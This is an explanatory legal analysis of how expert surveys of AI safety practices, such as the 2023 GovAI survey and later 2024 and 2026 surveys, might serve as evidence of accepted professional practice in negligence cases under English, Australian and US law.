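# Expert surveys on AI safety practices as evidence of accepted professional practice

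## What must a court decide about professional practice, and where could a survey help?

In expert surveys on AI safety practices, researchers ask people with professional knowledge of AI, including academic researchers, laboratory staff and policy specialists, which precautions AI developers should take. Typical precautions are testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, inviting outsiders to attack it in search of faults (red teaming), and giving it to a few users before widening access (staged release). The questions mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

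If someone harmed by an AI system sues its developer, the judge or jury may need to know which precautions competent developers accept as proper. Courts usually learn this from a few expert witnesses on each side, each of whom knows the field from one position in it. A survey can put the same question to a hundred experts. Lawyers could offer the result as evidence of accepted professional practice, meaning conduct that competent members of an occupation regard as proper, whether or not all of them follow it. How much that would help depends on what the court has to decide, which differs between England, Australia and the United States. Within the United States, it has long differed between doctors and most other defendants.

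### Negligence and reasonable care

Under negligence law, a person who carelessly harms someone else must pay for the damage. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, lists four things a claimant in England must show: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant's conduct fell below the required standard, this failure caused the loss, and the loss was foreseeable enough for the law to allow recovery.

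The taskforce in that title is a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It issued its final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. The statement is not binding on courts, but courts have decided few AI cases so far, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. The taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why courts could not apply ordinary negligence law to AI failures.

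A survey of safety practices is mainly relevant to the standard of care and whether the defendant met it. It cannot show that the developer owed the injured person a duty, and some claims will fail because there was none. Pinsent Masons reports in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of a model unless the model was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The taskforce takes a much stricter view of harm that a system causes while acting autonomously. A survey also cannot prove causation. A developer that skipped an outside red team is not liable for the omission if the red team would have missed the fault anyway.

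The ordinary standard is reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. Common practice in the trade is relevant because it shows which precautions are normal and feasible, but it does not settle the matter. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs went to sea without working radios, could not hear the forecast, and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug companies supplied no radios either, but Judge Learned Hand still found against the owner. In a passage that the law professor Philip Peters quotes in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (2002), Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

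American law still follows Hand. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often adopt. Its general Restatement on physical harm treats compliance with custom as evidence of care that "does not preclude a finding of negligence" (quoted in H2O's teaching casebook *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Custom here means what members of an industry or profession routinely do.

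English judges also look to the collective view of a trade in ordinary cases, often through written standards. In *Japp v Virgin Holidays Ltd*, a case about a hotel's glass doors, the court accepted that British Standards, though not binding, carry weight because they represent "the consensus of professional opinion and practical experience" on sensible precautions. The people who write a standard have to settle their differences and agree on a text that others can follow. A survey would collect individual opinions without that process.

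### Where professional opinion can decide the case

English law gives professional opinion a larger role when the defendant's work calls for special skill. The rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy that the doctor gave without a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", according to *A responsible body of medical men*, from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS. Lawyers widely accept this rule, known as the Bolam test, as the test for professional negligence in every field, according to the surveyors' reference service isurv in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

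A body of opinion, in this sense, is a group of practitioners, not necessarily the largest, who hold the same view on whether particular conduct is acceptable. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), Lord Scarman said that a patient does not win by producing competent doctors who think the decision wrong if an equally competent body of doctors supports it. A survey showing that 90 per cent of experts condemn what a developer did would therefore not be enough for a claimant to win. Under Bolam, the developer has a defence if the other 10 per cent amount to a responsible body, which depends only partly on their number.

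The House of Lords limited this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage in hospital after respiratory failure led to cardiac arrest, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject a body of opinion if it cannot be shown to have a logical basis. The law firm Timms notes in *Clinical Negligence* that he drew on two earlier cases, one against doctors and one against lawyers, in which the defence had failed because of a "lacuna in professional practice", meaning that practitioners had left a gap in their precautions and knowingly ran a grave risk. He added that a judge would very seldom be right to call a competent expert's genuine view unreasonable, and he did not do so in *Bolitho*.

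Under the Bolitho qualification, a judge must consider whether a professional opinion withstands logical analysis. To do this, the judge needs to know the reasons for the opinion, how its holders weighed the risk against the burden of the precaution, and whether they considered the alternatives. An expert witness can explain all this and be cross-examined on it. Survey percentages give the judge no reasoning to examine, however many respondents "somewhat agree".

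In the English case *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council*, a council had fitted its houses with windows that locked with a removable key, and tenants could not reach the key during a fire. *Landlord and tenant*, in the Law Gazette, reports that the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in July 2000. Skilled and careful people had produced similar designs, and *No Negligence in Design of Windows*, in Building Law Monthly, explains that the council was not negligent merely because it had failed to survey professional opinion before choosing. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could rely on a body of opinion that it never consulted. A survey published after the release might therefore help the defence, provided it captured what experts thought at the time of the release rather than after the accident.

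Australian parliaments wrote a modified version of Bolam into statute in the early 2000s, after a crisis in doctors' indemnity insurance. Under section 5O of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, a professional avoids liability by showing that, at the date of the service, peer opinion in Australia "widely accepted" the conduct as competent practice. A court may disregard peer opinion that it considers irrational. Acceptance need not be universal, and two conflicting opinions can both be widely accepted. The New South Wales Court of Appeal confirmed in *Dobler v Halverson* (2007) that the section is a defence, so the professional must prove the acceptance (summarised in Mondaq, 2009). If the defence fails, the court returns to the ordinary factors, such as how foreseeable and how likely the harm was, as the law firm Mills Oakley explains. Other states have similar provisions. Queensland's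 requires acceptance by "a significant number of respected practitioners in the field" (quoted in the legal journal Hearsay).

Section 5O seems the best suited of these rules to survey evidence, because whether a practice is "widely accepted" is at least partly a matter of counting. But the practice must be widely accepted "in Australia", so an international survey with five Australian respondents would be very weak evidence, however many people responded in total.

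American courts treated doctors differently. From the late nineteenth century, they let medical custom define the standard of care, so a jury could decide only whether the doctor had departed from it. In a later article, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, Peters gives two reasons for this privilege. Judges doubted that lay jurors could assess medical choices, and they trusted doctors to put patients before income. The privilege has since eroded. By Peters's count in 2002, eleven states and the District of Columbia had expressly refused to equate custom with reasonable care, and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test. Others kept custom as the standard, including Nebraska, whose Supreme Court restated it in 2018.

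In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines the standard of care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among comparable providers in similar circumstances. The drafters avoided the phrase "reasonable physician", although some summaries, such as UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, use it to describe the new rule. Peters, who advised the drafters, believes they feared that the word "reasonable" would leave jurors too free to invent medical norms. Under the wording they chose, custom is relevant and often persuasive, but the deciding test is what peers regard as competent. The drafters' commentary accepts that common practice may fall short of what the profession itself regards as competent, in which case following it is no defence for a doctor. States can choose whether to adopt the new standard.

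Peters also notes that the older rule relies on expert witnesses to testify about what doctors customarily do, though they often have no way of knowing what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. One commentator trained in both medicine and law concluded that proving custom would require a national survey. The idea of proving a professional standard by questionnaire arose in American medicine because the usual evidence was so weak.

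### Would a court treat AI developers as professionals?

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and no governing body can strike off a developer for doing it badly. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi argues that the professional tests could still apply, at least in American law. He argues that licences, degrees and ethical codes are neither necessary nor sufficient, since courts were applying malpractice rules to doctors and lawyers when both occupations were poorly organised. He thinks an occupation deserves the professional standard when its practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, when this makes bad outcomes unavoidable, and when society cannot do without the service.

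Choi finds that AI work meets these conditions only in part. Harm is unavoidable, but he doubted in 2024 that AI had become essential, and he thinks building neural networks leaves less to individual judgment than conventional programming does. Modellers reuse tools and settings that have worked before, and they can measure errors more easily, so experts may converge on common standards. This argument is mainly about training models. Decisions about whether to bring in outside testers or hold back a release for a month seem to leave plenty of room for judgment.

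For the near term, Choi favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Expert opinion about proper precautions would then matter little. Later, he would have courts apply the professional standard to matters on which experts cannot agree, and ordinary reasonable care to those on which they can. A survey that found near-unanimous support for a precaution would therefore be an argument against applying the professional standard to developers on that point. He adds in Lawfare that reasonableness works less well as a standard where opinion is deeply divided.

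American judges have been reluctant to recognize new professions. Danny Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* found that they had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard. The Arizona Supreme Court gave a reason in a 1985 case against Volkswagen, cited by Peters. Courts trust doctors to set their own standards "with primary regard to the protection of the public", but do not extend this trust to automotive engineers. A frontier developer sells a product in competition with rivals, so it looks much more like a car maker than a doctor. Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a true profession by creating the institutions it lacks, arguing that a new standard of care would do little without them. For now, an American developer sued for negligence should expect to be held to the ordinary standard.

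How an English court would decide is harder to predict. McNair's direction depended on the use of "some special skill or competence" and did not mention a licence, and the council in *Adams* was a landlord, not a firm of architects. On the other hand, the taskforce's draft statement, as HSF Kramer summarise it, reserves the test of what a reasonable body of the profession would have done for professionals who use AI to serve clients. For people who build AI systems, it refers to what "a reasonable programmer" could have predicted, and it says that expert evidence and industry guidance will be key. In Australia, the obstacle is the statute itself, because section 5O protects only a person "practising a profession" who provides a "professional service".

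A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that under ordinary reasonable care the jury evaluates the developer's conduct, while under the professional standard the profession sets the required level of care. Under ordinary reasonable care, jurors can learn from expert opinion that a precaution exists, works and costs little, but they can still demand more or less than the experts do. Under the professional standard, expert opinion can decide the question. It would be uncomfortable to give that power to a field with so few frontier developers, because the custom of the whole industry might be the habit of a handful of competing companies.

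### Practice, endorsement and minimum competence

A survey might measure what developers do (practice), what respondents say developers should do (endorsement), or the level below which experts would say a developer had failed to do the job properly (minimum competence). These three are easy to confuse.

In medicine, what practitioners do can differ widely from what is recommended. Peters reports that fifteen years after a major study showed that strict glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was receiving the recommended number of annual tests. Other researchers found that nearly half of physicians do not follow clinical practice guidelines. The recommendations were public and nobody seriously disputed the benefit, yet it would be odd to infer that half the profession is incompetent.

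Suppose a developer tests a new model thoroughly with its own staff and releases it without an outside red team. A fault that outsiders would probably have found then injures someone. Suppose also that four of the ten comparable developers had released their latest models without outside testers. In a survey of 100 experts, 92 agree that developers should commission an outside red team, but 55 of the same 100 say a competent developer could properly release a model after internal testing alone, while 45 say it could not. These answers are consistent because an expert can recommend outside testing without thinking that every competent developer must do it.

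The claimant's lawyer will cite the figure of 92, and the developer's lawyer will cite the figure of 55 and the four companies. Which figure matters depends on the legal test the court applies.

| Legal test | What the court asks about the release | Fact that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Would a reasonable developer have released without an outside red team? | All three, as evidence; none is conclusive |
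| Custom standard (traditional American medicine) | Did the developer depart from what its peers customarily do? | Practice |
| 2024 Restatement, section 5 | Do peers regard such a release as competent? | Minimum competence |
| Bolam test | Does a responsible body of peers accept such a release as proper? | Minimum competence, as judged by those who accept the release, even if they are few |
| Bolitho qualification | Does that body's view withstand logical analysis? | None of the three; the court needs reasons |
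| Section 5O | Did peers in Australia widely accept such a release as competent at the time? | Minimum competence, among Australian peers on that date |

On these figures, the developer would probably succeed under Bolam, since 55 of the 100 experts accept what it did, unless the judge found their reasoning illogical. It would have a fair case under section 5O if the experts were Australian. Under a custom standard, a split of six companies to four hardly shows a settled practice, and Choi notes that the American rule can also protect minority schools of thought. The claimant has a good chance only under ordinary negligence, where a jury may decide that an outside red team was cheap enough, and the danger serious enough, to make the omission unreasonable whatever the other four companies did.

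Endorsement doesn't decide the case in any row of the table, but it can still be useful. Under ordinary negligence, 92 endorsements are strong evidence against a developer's claim that nobody in the field thought the precaution worthwhile. If nearly every expert recommended a safeguard against a grave danger and hardly any company adopted it, the endorsements could also support an argument under Bolitho that the industry had knowingly left a gap in its precautions.

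A low rate of endorsement is also more informative to a court than a high one. Nearly every expert who thinks it incompetent to omit a precaution will also say that developers should take it, so the share who would condemn the omission can hardly exceed the share who endorse the precaution. If only 20 experts in 100 endorse outside red teams, then at most about 20 would call a release without one incompetent, and the developer is in a strong position under every test that depends on competence. If 92 endorse them, the number who would condemn the release could be 90, 45 or five, and researchers would have to ask the experts about the omission itself to find out.

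## What did experts say in the first survey of AI safety practices?

In spring 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, asked experts whether AI developers should adopt each of 50 safety practices. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported broad support for almost all of them. An earlier survey had asked about one such practice, but this was the first to cover so many. The researchers did not ask what a competent developer could properly leave out, so every result is an endorsement.

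### How the researchers ran the survey

The researchers invited 92 people and 51 responded (55.4 per cent). They used a purposive sample, choosing people for their expertise based on their publications and their positions at relevant organisations. Twenty-five of the 51 worked at "AGI labs", and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or non-profit organisations. The researchers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab as an organisation with the stated goal of building it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They also counted Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research, so the term covered the best-known frontier developers at the time.

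The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and contained 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Respondents rated their agreement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory, and between 36 and 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones.

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 each, which leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement. That is probably long enough for people who work on these questions every day to say whether they favour red teaming, but an expert witness in a negligence case would spend days on whether a particular developer should have used it on a particular model.

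On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, the researchers held an hour-long online workshop for the people they had invited, on how to create and implement safety practices for AGI labs. They reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have rated the practices just after a workshop on implementing them.

### What the respondents endorsed

The statements were short. The one on dangerous capability evaluations was "AGI labs should run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", followed by a few examples in brackets, including the ability to manipulate. The one on red teaming was "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models." The one on staged release was "AGI labs should deploy powerful models in stages", with a second sentence explaining that labs should begin with few applications and users and add more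 as they become confident that the model is safe. These statements did not specify how powerful a model must be, how long the testing should last or how good the results must be before release.

On average, 85.2 per cent of those who rated a statement somewhat or strongly agreed with it, and 4.6 per cent disagreed. The table lists the five practices with the highest mean scores and four that scored lower.

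| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Agreed strongly | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 50 of 51 | 47 | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 50 of 51 | 44 | 1.88 |
| Third-party audits of models | 50 of 51 | 43 | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on the use of models | 50 of 51 | 42 | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 50 of 51 | 42 | 1.76 |
| Staged release | 47 of 51 | 25 | 1.33 |
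| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 28 of 36 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Not deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 21 of 37 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 16 of 38 | 4 | 0.44 |

The headline figure of 98 per cent for each of the first five practices therefore represents 50 of 51 people. On evaluations, the remaining person answered "I don't know", while on red teaming one respondent strongly disagreed. A court applying the Bolam test would want to know whether the respondent who disagreed had a serious argument against outside red teams or chose the wrong answer by mistake, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

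Staged release shows why the mean matters as well as the percentage. With 92 per cent support it looks nearly as popular as red teaming, but 22 of its 47 supporters agreed only "somewhat". The practice was not new, since OpenAI had released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a smaller version and putting out the full model eight months later. "Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" suggests that respondents may have agreed less strongly because the right way to release a model depends on circumstances that the survey statement didn't specify. If so, many of these experts would accept some releases that were not staged, and a developer that did not stage its release would want to argue that it was one of them.

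Notifying other labs was the only practice that fewer than half of respondents endorsed. Supporters still outnumbered the five who disagreed by three to one. Another 11 neither agreed nor disagreed, and six did not know.

The least endorsed practices may be more useful in court than the most endorsed ones, because a low rate of endorsement limits how many experts could think it incompetent to omit a practice. Suppose a developer is sued for releasing a model far more capable than anything on the market. Of the 37 people who rated the statement against such releases, 16 did not endorse it, so the claimant would struggle to show that the profession condemned such releases. This reasoning works only if respondents understood the statement. Only 29 of 51 endorsed "enterprise risk management", a general method for handling risk across a whole organisation, but 13 answered "I don't know", and the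 authors concluded that many had not heard of it. Some of those 13 might have endorsed it after a short explanation.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues had asked about one of these practices, pre-publication review, in an earlier survey, published in 2021 as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers who had had papers accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524 who completed at least part of the survey, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it. In 2023, 50 of 51 respondents (98 per cent) agreed that AGI labs should review their research for potential harms before publication. Opinion may well have moved in three and a half years, but Zhang and colleagues had also asked about universities and governments as well as companies, and had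 surveyed a much broader group, most of whom did not specialise in AI safety or policy. Opposing lawyers could each cite one of these results as the view of a respectable body of experts.

### What the authors wanted the survey for

The authors wrote for AI companies, regulators and standard-setting bodies, not for courts. In their simple model of how safety practices become law, companies first try out different practices, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies draw on them, and legislators then write the standards into law. The survey was mainly meant to help best practices emerge by finding out which ideas already had broad support and which needed more work. The authors hoped that labs would check their own conduct against the list for gaps, and that officials drafting rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain would use it to set priorities.

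This purpose is awkward for a claimant who wants to prove what the profession accepted in 2023. A developer's lawyer would certainly read the court the abstract's statement that best practices "have not yet emerged". The claimant could reply that experts can agree on what should happen before companies have settled into doing it. That is a fair answer under ordinary negligence but does not help much under a custom standard.

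The survey records opinion from a few months before companies began to write frontier safety policies, their own protocols for keeping the risks of their most advanced models at an acceptable level. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the evaluation organisation METR, a developer piloted the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time of the report. If a model released in June 2023 injured someone, the survey would be good evidence of which precautions experts knew about and favoured at the time. It is much weaker evidence for a model released in 2026, particularly on points that divided respondents in 2023, such as whether labs should assess a model's risks before using it internally.

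At the workshop, the organisers asked what was holding back the creation and spread of best practices. Participants suggested that liability was one obstacle, because people who sue a lab could use its disclosure of a risk as evidence. They also mentioned the lack of agreed criteria for audits and evaluations. An expert could therefore endorse audits while knowing that the field had not agreed on what made a good audit.

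The survey paper acknowledges that agreement would probably have been lower if its abstract statements had instead specified exactly how a lab should carry out each practice. It nevertheless calls the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because practices with broad support can be worked out in detail later. That order makes sense for people drafting a standard, who can agree on the principle of outside testing first and argue about the length of the tests afterwards. A court, however, has to start with the details. If a developer gave outside testers four days with a model and they missed a fault, both sides may agree that developers should use outside testers, but they will disagree about whether four days was enough.

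### Two outside evaluations

In May 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research papers, released two evaluations of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy, and they disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. Reinstein and Pacchiardi quote the evaluators' criticisms at more length in a forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025).

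In the abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator warns that it is hard to infer from agreement in principle what would happen in the real world, and asks whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed a product. Judges and juries face much the same question in an ordinary negligence case. The survey did not ask respondents to weigh any of the 50 practices against its drawbacks, so they could endorse all of them without giving anything up.

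The paper acknowledges part of this and adds a problem of timing. The survey did not specify when labs should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the period when AGI is close. An expert thinking of the later period was not saying that a lab was wrong to release a model without an audit in 2023. The survey also did not establish why respondents agreed or disagreed, which limits its use under the Bolitho qualification. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later put 98 statements to a larger group on the same scale and gave respondents room to explain their answers.

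The first evaluator also suspected that people who already favoured strict safety norms were over-represented, and noted that more than 40 per cent of respondents worked at AGI labs. The share was nearer half, at 25 of 51. The published percentage is lower because some respondents named more than one sector, and the authors divided by the total number of sectors named instead of the number of respondents. They had again anticipated much of the criticism. They wrote that their list of invitees probably favoured experts they knew, that those who replied may have differed from those who did not, and that future surveys should include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They were less worried about the small number of respondents, because they believed that the 92 invitees included a large share of the leading experts in a small field.

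Some of the agreement may come from lab employees approving of labs' existing practices, a criticism that the second evaluator raised and the authors do not list among their limitations. The authors took their statements partly from what individual labs already did or planned to do, and partly from published proposals and conversations with colleagues. Lab employees were then the largest group of respondents. A developer that had followed one of these practices could still cite the approval in a Bolam defence, but the approval is much weaker as evidence that the list contains the right precautions. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices, including protection for whistleblowers and independent safety advisory boards. Only two of these came from more than one person.

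Finally, Reinstein asks whether the authors overstated the consensus. One passage he quotes in support is from an evaluator who could not see how the results led to the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. That conclusion does not follow from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about what labs do. But the authors had also searched public information and found no sign that any AGI lab had a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or a board committee on risk. This only suggests a gap, since a lab might have had one of these without announcing it.

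The charge has more force against the presentation of the main finding. According to the abstract, participants "on average, agreed with all" of the statements. For notifying other labs, the average is 0.44, which is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". *New Survey*, a June 2023 blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, goes further, reporting "overwhelming support" for many of the practices, though it adds that the details still need work. The second evaluator wanted the caveats to be more prominent in the results, since agreement with a practice could mean many different things. The clearest caveat is in the paper's limitations section, which says that the why, how and when of each practice are "still very much up for debate".

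## What have later expert surveys added?

The experts who answered in 2023 could recommend a precaution without saying whether it works, why they favoured it or what they would give up to have it. Surveys published in 2024 and 2026 address some of these gaps. One team also asked who is responsible for reducing the risks of AI, which is closer to the question of a developer's legal duty, but no team asked which precautions a competent developer may leave out.

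### Whether the precautions work

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how well 27 measures would reduce "systemic risks". The European Union uses this term for harms that come from the most capable models and could spread through a whole society. The researchers divided these risks into four kinds: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers.

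The researchers invited 303 people with recognised expertise, and 76 completed the survey in August 2024. Of these, 29 specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and eight in critical infrastructure. Only six worked in industry, whereas nearly half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs.

Each expert rated every measure four times, once for each kind of risk. For each of the eight measures that the researchers singled out as priorities, the table gives the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed that it would be effective.

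| Measure | Lowest share, across the four risks | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment, including dangerous capability evaluations | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| External assessment of the developer's own testing | 63% | 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
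| Risk-focused governance, such as a chief risk officer | 59% | 79% |
| Limits on risk or capability set by a third party | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

These are all majorities, but they are well short of the 2023 result, when 50 of 51 respondents endorsed third-party audits. For at least one kind of risk in 2024, 38 per cent of respondents did not agree that audits would effectively reduce it. Some of them may have been neutral or answered "I don't know", and the two groups of respondents were very different. Still, a respondent could favour audits in general while doubting that they help against a particular danger. A court would be interested in the danger that injured the claimant, so the figure for that danger matters more than a general endorsement.

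In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom were current or former US government employees. The researchers, who worked mainly at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026. They asked respondents to score several ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from one (not effective) to five (highly effective).

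Model testing and evaluation came first, with 74 per cent of respondents rating it four or five. The chapter summary gives the figure as 79 per cent, perhaps because one calculation excludes respondents who were unsure. Technical safeguards came second and international coordination last.

This is the survey's main finding on oversight before deployment, but it is general, since "testing and evaluation" could mean a week of checks by the developer's own staff or months of work by outsiders. In written answers, many respondents were more specific about who should be able to test. They complained that the government has no independent means of evaluating AI systems and depends on vendors whose claims it cannot check. That supports an argument for outside scrutiny, but the respondents were criticizing the government's capacity, not any developer's conduct.

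### Why an effective precaution may still be optional

Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure "would effectively reduce" each risk if providers of large models implemented it, and told respondents to assume that it was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". The instruction suits the survey's intended readers, officials working out what the EU's AI Act should require of developers. It stops respondents from rating a measure lower because they expect companies to evade it. In a negligence case, however, it has respondents take for granted much of what the parties would argue about.

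If no law required it, a developer that commissioned an outside audit before releasing a model in 2024 would have faced a delay that its rivals could avoid. No regulator would have checked the auditor's work, and the available auditors might not have been very good. An expert can believe that a compulsory, well-run audit reduces risk and still think that a competent developer could do without the kind of audit available then.

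Incident reporting, the highest-rated measure, depends even more on the assumptions. The researchers described it as disclosing harms, near misses and security threats to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". Such a report does little good unless a recipient is responsible for reading it and warning others.

The researchers warn that their percentages "should not necessarily be interpreted as direct endorsements of implementation". They did not ask respondents to consider what the measures would cost, so an expert could rate a measure as effective and still oppose adopting it. Several participants also objected that the measures' effectiveness depended on large "ifs".

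The same gap exists outside AI. Most fire engineers would probably agree that sprinklers reduce deaths in house fires, but they would not necessarily call a builder incompetent for omitting them where building rules don't require them. They would first have to believe that the benefit justified the cost in that house, that the alarms and exits did not already give enough protection, and that any competent builder would have known this. An AI expert would have to make the same kinds of judgments before condemning a developer for releasing a model without an audit, and the 2024 survey covers none of them.

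The ratings are still useful to a claimant in ordinary negligence, because they are evidence of whether a precaution would have worked and whether it could have been carried out. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91 per cent of experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They counted everyone who had not ticked "not feasible", which appears to include people who answered "I don't know". They also defined feasibility as sufficient scientific and technical understanding, so the figure doesn't show whether a company could afford the measure. Even so, a developer would find it awkward to argue that outside audits were impossible in 2024 when 98 per cent of these experts had not rated them "not feasible".

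As with endorsements, a low figure may help a defendant more than a high one helps a claimant. For one kind of harm, only 62 per cent of experts thought audits effective, even on the most favourable assumptions. A developer sued over that kind of harm could argue that a large minority of experts were unconvinced.

### What experts chose when they had to choose

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the ten measures, out of 27, that would work best in combination. The 2023 researchers had not made respondents choose between measures. Third-party audits were the most popular choice, but slightly more than a third of the experts left them out of their ten.

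The researchers also report that more than 40 per cent of respondents chose each of the eight priority measures. A measure chosen by 41 per cent would be only slightly more popular than average, because if every expert picks ten measures out of 27, the average measure appears on 37 per cent of the lists. Respondents were also still weighing precautions against each other, whereas a developer has to weigh them against money and time.

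Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how policy should balance the speed of AI development against safety. Of those who responded, 38 per cent chose a "balanced" approach, 32 per cent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 per cent favoured speed to some degree. About three-quarters of the group thought testing effective, but only about a third would generally put safety ahead of speed. These answers are compatible, because someone who wants balance may well accept a month's delay for testing. But they suggest that a high rating for a precaution is a poor guide to how much delay the respondent would tolerate for it.

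### Reasons a judge could examine

Uuk and colleagues also invited respondents to explain their answers and received about 120 pages of comments, which a judge applying the Bolitho qualification could analyse.

The comments on staged release, which did not make the list of eight priorities, show why experts disagreed about it. Supporters wrote that it lets a developer find unforeseen problems while few people are exposed to them, and that other industries and ordinary software companies already do it. Sceptics replied that some dangers appear only when a system has many and varied users, that criminals can wait for the full release, and that the precaution is less useful if the developer will eventually let anyone download the model.

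A judge can test these objections against the facts of a case. Suppose a developer releases a new model to all its customers at once, and an unforeseen fault injures several of them. If the fault would have shown up among the first thousand users, the objection that criminals can wait out a staged release does not answer the claim. If a patient criminal harmed the claimant instead, the objection is a good one, because a staged release would probably only have delayed the crime. A body of opinion against staged release might therefore withstand logical analysis in the second case but not in the first.

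The comments on audits and risk assessments are similarly divided. Several experts thought a company's internal assessment could be biased towards deployment, because the company wants to release its product. This is an argument against relying on internal testing alone. Others pointed out that auditors had no standard methods for many risks. On the related proposal that outside firms check a developer's own testing, several doubted that such firms had enough expertise, particularly in CBRN risks, and some feared they would become "rubber stamps". A developer could use these doubts about outsiders to explain why it trusted its own specialists over those it could have hired in 2024.

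The published comments have a serious weakness as evidence. The researchers condensed them into summaries, with help from an AI model whose work they checked, and attributed most points to "several" or "multiple" experts. A judge cannot tell whether three or 20 people held a view, or whether those who gave a reason also rated the measure as ineffective. But 57 of the 76 respondents allowed the researchers to publish their names, so a lawyer who found a useful argument in the summaries could ask them to testify.

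### Who should reduce the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shifted the focus from precautions to who should take them. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, starting with 272 experts from 37 countries and ending with 214. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the distribution of ratings and anonymous colleagues' written reasons for them. This process is somewhat closer than an ordinary survey to how a committee writes a standard, although the participants never had to agree on a text.

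The study covered 24 risks, from fraud to weapons development. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They scored seven kinds of actor for each risk, from one (not at all responsible) to five (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) both received a median of four or five on nearly all the risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI but don't use it received two or three on most risks.

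The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60 per cent of experts gave the median score and at least 90 per cent came within one point of it. The ratings for general-purpose developers met this test on most risks. Users' responsibility is less clear, because the results section rates it as moderate at most, while the discussion describes it as moderate to high across many risks. The second description would better support a developer's argument that a careless user was to blame.

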